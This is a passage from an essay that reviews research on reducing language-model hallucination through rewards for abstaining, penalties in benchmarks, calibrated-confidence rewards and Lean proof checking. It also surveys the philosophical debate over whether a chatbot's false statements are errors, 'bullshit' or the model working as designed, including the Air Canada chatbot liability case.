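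Preference training did badly here, but better when the models had documents to consult. With documents, it raised the share of right answers from 37.7% to 42.9% and lowered the share of wrong ones from 54.1% to 49.6%.

The last two rows differ only in how the grader treats "I don't know". Both rewards give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The simpler reward also gives "I don't know" −1, while the other gives it 0. The effect shows up in small groups of answers:

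| Four answers to one question | Advantage of "I don't know" when its reward is −1 | Advantage when its reward is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Three wrong, one "I don't know" | 0 | +1.73 |
| One right, two wrong, one "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| One right, three "I don't know" | −0.58 | −0.58 |

With the simpler reward, "I don't know" has a negative advantage whenever another answer in the group is right and zero advantage when all the others are wrong, so it eventually disappears. When "I don't know" has its own reward, it becomes more common on questions where the model keeps failing and less common where the model could have answered. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained this way answered "I don't know" 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. The model trained with the simpler reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

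A separate reward can also fail. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 can make a model abstain on every question early in training. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the model cannot recover. This collapse is not inevitable, since Wei and colleagues' model avoided it.

The reward for "I don't know" sets how confident a model should be before it answers. If the probability of being right is p, an answer earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. With a reward of a for "I don't know", answering pays when p is greater than (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a, testing on CRAG with documents available:

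| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model became more cautious as the threshold rose, but not cautious enough. If it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 75%, it would normally have been right on well over 75% of those questions. In the last row it was right on 76%, so it was probably still answering many questions it should have declined.

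Wei and colleagues used language models to judge the answers. Their main model's hallucination rate on CRAG stayed between 18.2% and 20.2% with three different judges, so the result is unlikely to be due to a quirk of one judge. The judges could still share some mistakes.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Leading models still guess even though a better reward is simple, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit.

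Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The second scores 70% and the first 60%, although the second has made 30 false statements. If the scoring deducted one point for each false statement, the first would score 60 points and the second 40.

Kalai and colleagues want tests to include such a penalty and to state it in the question. With a penalty of L points for an error and no points for abstaining, a model that has a probability p of being right expects

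p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, we set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. A model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it when the penalty is 1 point, because it expects to gain 0.2 points, but should abstain when the penalty is 3, because it expects to lose 0.6. The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.67. The *Nature* version uses 3.

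For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. They report the share of right answers, and the share of right answers minus the share of wrong answers. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the hallucination rate, to within about a percentage point.

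| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

These figures come from deliberately difficult questions, so they are much higher than we would expect in everyday use. Kalai and colleagues also used each model's default settings, so the comparison is not controlled. But the figures do show how the choice of score affects a ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy of the four models, but it ranks above GPT-5 and Grok 4 when a point is deducted for each wrong answer.

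The check greatly reduced the number of wrong answers for every model, but it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 points for errors, the check improved every model's score. Every model's score also improved when the questions stated that there was no penalty for errors, but that result is less informative because it came from a different procedure. Abstaining made no sense without a penalty, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a procedure that picked the better of the two answers.

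Telling the models about the penalty did not make them cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. This suggests that better instructions won't be enough unless developers also train models to follow them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, and that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

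### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could instead give its best answer along with a probability that the answer is right, leaving users to decide how much confidence they need. The usual reward for right answers gives a model no reason to get this probability right. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the questions in a group, and its favourite answer is right for 70% of them while a second answer is right for the rest. If it gives its favourite a probability of q, its expected reward is

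0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Suppose an answer is correct 70% of the time and a model gives it with probability q. If the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is highest when q is 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when q is 0.70. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise predicts that training on a reward of 1 or 0 will make models overconfident. This may help explain why some models lose calibration in post-training.

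*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from researchers at MIT, proposes a reward that also covers the confidence a model states. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is now the stated confidence, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule. A right answer with a stated confidence of 0.7 receives a reward of 0.91, and a wrong one with the same confidence receives −0.49. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

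Cross-entropy would not work as the penalty here, even though it is also strictly proper. If a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, accurately reporting that chance would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model could score 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score prevents this because it can never exceed 1.

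The MIT researchers report that their reward improves both accuracy and calibration, while the usual reward often damages calibration and leads to more wrong answers. However, the model also writes its stated confidence, which can be unstable. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* found that a model often stated different levels of confidence when it gave the same answer several times. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to improve on this by using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

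A similar reward shows how close this training is to supervised learning. Suppose a model chooses among several options, giving option a the probability p_a. A program picks an option according to these probabilities and gives it the reward c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Narrow Decision Models* explains that the average update then points in exactly the same direction as supervised training with the Brier score as the loss. In symbols, with ∇ for the effect of a small change in each weight, the average update is

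Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ln p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (c_a − p_a)²

The final sum is the Brier score over all the options. A language model trained this way learns from right answers just as a classifier does, even though it gets feedback on only one option at a time.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a program can check a numerical answer against a key, but a proof in ordinary prose needs a human reader. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Three former medallists graded its written proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had explained why this kind of grading was a problem for training: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those."

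Research problems are even harder to grade. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge posed by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI said after experts had commented that at least five attempts were probably correct, but that one it had been confident in was wrong.

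Lean, the proof-checking language, removes much of this difficulty once a person or a model has translated the theorem and its proof into it. The check doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof sounds or how many people believe the theorem. But the formal statement must still express what the mathematician meant, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*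 (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point.

For the remaining results, readers are in much the same position as with any other confident text from a language model. Experts typically need months or years to review major results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI had set a higher standard for an earlier, much smaller release. It said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

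These releases concern checks on finished proofs and don't reveal how OpenAI trained the models. They do show how widely a reliable training signal could apply. Lean can check a formal proof without human help, so developers can use the result as a reward as often as they like. No comparable program exists for most claims about history, medicine or other people.

### Does the training help with other questions?

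Someone who thinks language models differ in kind from supervised models can accept that post-training rewards correct answers to questions with an answer key, but argue that most questions people ask don't have one. That argument is much weaker if this training also makes models more truthful on questions that can't be checked this way.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of scoring answers for correctness extend beyond the questions used in training. Wei and colleagues trained their models only on CRAG, and the separate reward for "I don't know" also reduced wrong answers on the three other sets of factual questions. On GSM8K, it lowered the share of wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7% and raised accuracy slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. OpenAI's Olympiad model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Two of its developers described this to Scientific American as a major step towards solving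 hallucination, but one unanswered problem is weak evidence.

Training on one task can also make a model worse at another. Wei and colleagues used supervised training to teach another copy of Llama to abstain. They had the original model answer each CRAG question 256 times, and if none of its answers was right, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". The resulting model overused this response, giving it on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems, and its accuracy there fell to 2.4%.

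Rewarding a model only for right answers may make its statements less accurate. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) argues that models trained to reason at length make more false statements. A model can reach a right answer through false steps, and a reward for the answer alone would reinforce those steps too. The paper therefore adds a second reward for the average factual accuracy of the steps, but this requires a way to check each one.

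All these tests have answer keys, so they can't directly show what happens on questions that nobody can check. The closest substitute is a question that experts can grade only after the model has answered it. First Proof used such questions, and at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, while one confident attempt was wrong. It didn't compare the model with one that hadn't been trained on checkable problems, so it can't show whether that training helped.

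The effect of post-training also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. In Wei and colleagues' main experiment, the separate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. The change came mostly from the model withholding answers that were likely to be wrong, on questions outside its training set, rather than from learning new facts. To do that, it needed some way to tell what it knew from what it was guessing. The reward taught it to use that distinction, but much of the information behind it probably came from pretraining, since base models' calibration shows that they already have some of it.

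Scoring answers for correctness after pretraining weakens the thesis that models trained without ground truth differ in kind from supervised models. The same network can later learn from right and wrong answers, so any difference in kind belongs to a stage of training and not to language models as such. Each penalised answer also gives the network an example marked as false, which learners in Gold's game lack when they see only true examples. And if rewards on a few thousand questions can make a model more truthful on others, the model must have learned something relevant to truthfulness during pretraining.

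The thesis remains strongest where nobody has a reliable answer key. If the raters, the reference documents and most of the pretraining text share a mistake, a penalty for errors will only make the model more likely to repeat it.

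## Is a false statement the model's error or the model working as designed?

Developers who penalise a chatbot for its errors have already decided what counts as an error. Counting false statements conflicts with the fifth step of the difference-in-kind thesis, which is that a false statement is not a training error. Karpathy made a similar point in a statement that Willison quoted in December 2023. He called language models "dream machines" and said that a prompt starts the dream, and the result is usually useful. People call it a hallucination only when they judge it to be false. Karpathy said that although this looks like a bug, the model is doing what it always does.

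Marcus describes the process much as Karpathy does. Everything a language model outputs, true or false, comes from statistically reconstructing which words are likely in a context, and the model never checks facts. Even a model trained on perfect data would produce some falsehoods, because the process that lets it generalise also produces hallucinations. Yet Marcus calls the falsehoods errors and blames the design. He and Karpathy agree about how the model works, so they must disagree about the standard for judging its output.

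### One process, right and wrong answers

A classifier's right and wrong answers also come from one process. The photograph sorter uses the same weights and softmax formula whether it labels a dog "pet" or "person", and everybody calls the second label an error. Similarly, a pupil who always expands a(b + c) as ab + c gets the right answer when a is 1 or c is 0. The pupil uses the same rule on the other problems, but the teacher still marks those answers wrong.

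An error is a mismatch between an answer and a standard, while a malfunction is a departure from how a device normally works. Karpathy's remark is a good argument that false statements are not malfunctions, which means engineers will not find a broken part to replace, but the statements could still be errors.

The same algorithm produces true and false statements, but calling it "one process" also hides a difference developers can use in the probabilities it computes. The model in the birthday example put all its probability on the correct date when it had learned the birthday, and spread it across different dates when it hadn't. The separation is less clear in real base models, but they still tend to give right answers more probability than wrong ones.

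### Four standards

The training loss is the standard closest to how the model is built. It scores only probabilities and doesn't classify sentences as right or wrong. On the Australian corpus, the loss is lowest for a model that still produces "Sydney" about three times in ten. In reinforcement learning, the reward replaces the loss as the standard, and if the raters prefer a confident falsehood, the true answer gets a lower reward.

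Another standard is the designer's purpose. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) infer ChatGPT's purpose from its fine-tuning, which aims for coherent, accurate and harmless output. A factual mistake fails the aim of accuracy. But they hesitate to call it an error, because software developers typically use "error" for a general flaw in how a program was developed and "bug" for a program that doesn't run as intended. They prefer the broader term "issue". In their view, ChatGPT is designed to answer most prompts correctly, but some mistakes are inevitable because there is so much training data and resources for fine-tuning are limited.

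That is a reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't make any particular mistake acceptable. A factory may expect one light bulb in a thousand to fail, but the bulb that fails is still defective.

A third possibility is to judge an answer by what the user asked for. Fisher (2024) argues in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that a model's output is "truth-apt" when the user asks for facts, meaning that it makes sense to call the output true or false. When the user asks for a story, the output is not truth-apt. On this view, the standard can change between prompts in a single conversation.

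Finally, on a common view, there is a norm that people should have adequate grounds for what they assert. Even a true statement can break this norm. If a model has not learned somebody's birthday but guesses the right date, its answer is correct, but a person who stated the date on that basis would have broken the norm. Somebody who repeats a false statement from a normally reliable encyclopedia can still meet it.

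The table shows what would count as a failure under each standard.

| Standard | Base model | Chatbot | Novel-writing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss or reward | Probabilities that differ from the frequencies in the text | Any answer that the grader scores low | Probabilities that differ from those in its training novels |
| Designer's purpose | An implausible continuation | A false answer to a factual question | An incoherent story |
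| User's question | "Sydney", if the user wants to know the capital | A false answer, unless the user asked for fiction | A wrong date, if the novelist asks when a real battle took place |
| Norm of assertion | None, since continuing a text is not asserting it | An answer without adequate grounds, even a true one, if chatbots can assert anything | None, since a story doesn't assert its contents |

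"Working as designed" fairly describes a base model that makes a false statement. If the prompt is the opening of a flat-earth pamphlet, a model that continues with sound geography predicts the text badly. The description doesn't fit a chatbot whose developers trained it to answer accurately. A chatbot's false statement can still meet two of the standards: the training loss or reward, if the grader fails to penalise it, and the norm of assertion, if the chatbot had adequate grounds for it.

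Supervised models can also satisfy their training objective while failing their users. A classifier that reproduces a wrong ImageNet label does what its training loss rewards, but it gives the wrong answer to a user who wants to know what is in the picture. This gap therefore can't distinguish language models from supervised models.

### The charge of bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, think that chatbots fail by the norms of speech even when they are right. *ChatGPT is bullshit* uses "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did in his essay "On Bullshit". A bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, whereas a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Fisher's example is a visiting politician who says that the people make the town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

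Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, in which the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions, it trivially doesn't intend to convey truths, and any intentions it does have come from its design, which is meant to produce convincing text. They accept that true sentences may be more likely continuations than false ones if people are more accurate than chance, but reply that a human bullshitter can also be right more often than chance without caring about the truth.

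By the same argument, a stone is indifferent to the truth. Hicks and colleagues exclude stones because ChatGPT produces text and seems to perform speech acts such as assertion. But if a developer made the photograph sorter print "This animal is a pet" instead of a label, it would produce sentences that look like assertions. It has no intentions, so it would then seem to qualify as a soft bullshitter. Its developers trained it on recorded answers, and it would qualify even if all those answers were correct. If so, whether a model is a soft bullshitter does not depend on whether it had ground truth in training.

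The case for hard bullshit in "ChatGPT is bullshit" is more tentative. The paper compares ChatGPT's development to artificial selection and suggests that selection can give a system something like intentions. ChatGPT's intention would be to pass as a normal conversation partner. But if selection creates goals, those goals depend on what training rewards. By this reasoning, developers who reward correct answers give the model a goal of being right, at least on questions the grader can judge.

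Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive. Actors rehearsing a play are indifferent to whether their lines are true, but nobody accuses them of bullshitting. Hicks and colleagues could answer that their definition of soft bullshit doesn't require a motive, but then the argument is mostly about who is using Frankfurt's word properly.

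Routledge also compares a language model to a compass. A compass needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. Even a needle that works perfectly can mislead a hiker who wants geographic north, because it points to magnetic north. Maps show hikers the difference between the two norths in each region, but nobody has a similar map of the subjects on which text departs from the facts.

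*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025), a longer reply, draws on philosophical theories of what gives an artefact its function. Hicks and colleagues derive ChatGPT's function from its design as an imitator of human text. If function depends instead on the uses that makers and users plan for a product, answering questions correctly is plausibly part of a chatbot's function.

### Checking as a standard

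Fisher has a more basic worry about the charge that language models are indifferent to the truth. A speaker normally says something only by having the right intentions. When wind in the trees makes a "shhh" sound, it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. If language models lack intentions, they may not say anything either, and then they can't be indifferent to the truth of what they say.

Fisher's solution is to define bullshitting by a procedure instead of a mental state. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it responds to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed whether its response is true. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT produced a detailed account of a fall in the summer of 1992, including the presence of photographers. In November, it answered the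 same prompt by stating that no such incident was documented. Fisher first thought ChatGPT had begun checking its output, but she notes that other users could still get false accounts.

On Fisher's definition, a system can stop bullshitting by checking a draft against other sources, or by passing a calculation to a program such as Wolfram Alpha. This holds even if the output is false and the sources are bad. Google's glue answer would probably not count as bullshitting, because the feature took the advice from a web page. An unaided model's answer would count even if it were correct. Fisher also considers a system that checks its drafts and releases only the false ones, which she says would be doing something like lying but not bullshitting.

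The definition leaves some doubt about what counts as checking. Fisher cites semantic entropy, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, as an attempt at checking, and describes it as looking for a model's claims in reference texts. But semantic entropy compares a model's answers only with one another, and it is unclear whether that counts as assessing them for truth.

### Errors in scientific models

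Scientists use generative models to predict things that nobody has observed yet, so they can't avoid choosing a standard. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, discusses a definition from Aithal and colleagues that looks only at the model. It treats an output x as a hallucination if

q(x) ≤ ε

where q(x) is the probability density that the model gives to x and ε is a small threshold. Aithal and colleagues tested this on artificial data, such as points drawn from eight well-separated clusters. Any point between the clusters was certainly wrong. A filter based on the definition removed 95% of the hallucinations and kept most of the good outputs.

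Rathkopf thinks this is reasonable for artificial data but not for research. An output that lies between known clusters may be a mistake or a discovery, and scientists can't tell which from the model's probabilities. They have to compare the output with the thing they are studying. Text has the same problem. With a threshold of 0.05, the filter would keep "Sydney", which has a probability of 0.30, and would discard somebody's actual birthday if the model gave it a probability of 1 in 365.

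Some errors measured against the world are more harmful than others. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, sometimes generates detailed structure where none exists, and some medical imaging models have added fracture-like lines to images of unbroken bones. Rathkopf calls an error a "corrosive hallucination" if it is substantively misleading and researchers have no systematic way to anticipate it. He accepts that generative models will always produce some hallucinations, but argues that the corrosive ones are avoidable. Developers can build scientific theory into training, and researchers can screen outputs, for example by using AlphaFold's confidence scores.

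Suppose two models each predict 1,000 structures. Model A gets 100 wrong, but its confidence scores flag 95 of those. Model B gets 20 wrong and flags none. Model B is more accurate, but model A leaves researchers with 5 unflagged errors instead of 20. Model A may well be the better tool, as long as it doesn't also flag most of its good predictions.

This depends on the confidence scores staying reliable on new problems. Rathkopf himself warns that past success does not guarantee success in unfamiliar settings, where researchers most want predictions.

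### What to call a false statement

Pantsar and Fabry reject the three popular metaphors for chatbot mistakes and recommend plain terms such as "factually incorrect" and "wrong". A hallucination is a perceptual experience without a stimulus, but chatbots don't perceive anything, and producing language isn't perception. "Confabulation", which some writers prefer, often means filling a gap in memory, and a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. "Bullshitting" suggests an agenda.

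Pantsar and Fabry's standard for a metaphor is strict, since technical terms often keep little of their original meaning. Few engineers, for example, expect an artificial neuron to behave like a living cell. Rathkopf also finds "hallucination" misleading but keeps it, because the word is already in wide use and a new one would make a difficult discussion harder. Pantsar and Fabry object to this sort of tolerance because some people will take the words literally, and may then trust a chatbot with emotional problems as they would trust a person. Researchers could test whether the words have this effect. Pantsar and Fabry cite related research on people's tendency to humanise machines, but it doesn't compare the effects of different words.

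Much of the remaining disagreement is about vocabulary. People can agree that a user wanted a fact, that the chatbot's answer was false and that the program ran as its developers built it, yet still differ over whether to call the answer an error, an issue, a hallucination or a confabulation. Their choice of word doesn't change any prediction about the chatbot. In this sense, Karpathy's "not a bug" and Marcus's "error" are compatible.

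A difference in wording matters when it changes what people count. The two common definitions of hallucination classify "Sydney" differently, so two teams could report different rates for the same answers. The choice of standard can also reverse a ranking. On the Australian corpus, the 0.70/0.30 model has a lower training loss than the 0.99/0.01 model but scores worse on a factual test when answers are drawn at random. Applying Fisher's standard would require auditing how a system checks its answers, which a list of right and wrong answers doesn't show. Judging chatbots by the norm of assertion would mean marking down lucky guesses, so a test would have to measure confidence as well as accuracy.

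### Who answers for a falsehood

Saying that the model is working as designed gives developers more to answer for, even if it can sound like an excuse. If false answers are a normal result of the design, developers knew about them when they released the product and can't say, as they could of a rare malfunction, that they had not foreseen them. Hicks and colleagues share the concern that "hallucination" lets companies blame the model for faulty output. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that the word helps companies hide a weakness of their products, though they offer no direct evidence of that motive.

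A chatbot can't take the blame for a mistake in any useful sense, though chatbots often apologise when a user points one out. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz explain that people apologise to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust. They argue that chatbots only echo what people say in such situations, and that there are reasons to doubt that chatbots are agents capable of apologising.

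Responsibility therefore falls on people and companies. *Your chatbot, your responsibility?* (Davis, 2025) describes an example. In 2022, a customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot linked to the airline's policy, but its own summary wrongly indicated that he could claim the reduction after travelling. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had intentions or had asserted anything.

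Pantsar and Fabry think users share the responsibility for dealing with chatbot mistakes, and need to understand how the software works to do so. That is reasonable for a student who submits a chatbot's essay without checking the references, but less so for a customer who asks a company about its own rules. The Air Canada customer could have found the correct policy by following the link in the chatbot's answer, but the tribunal still held the airline liable.
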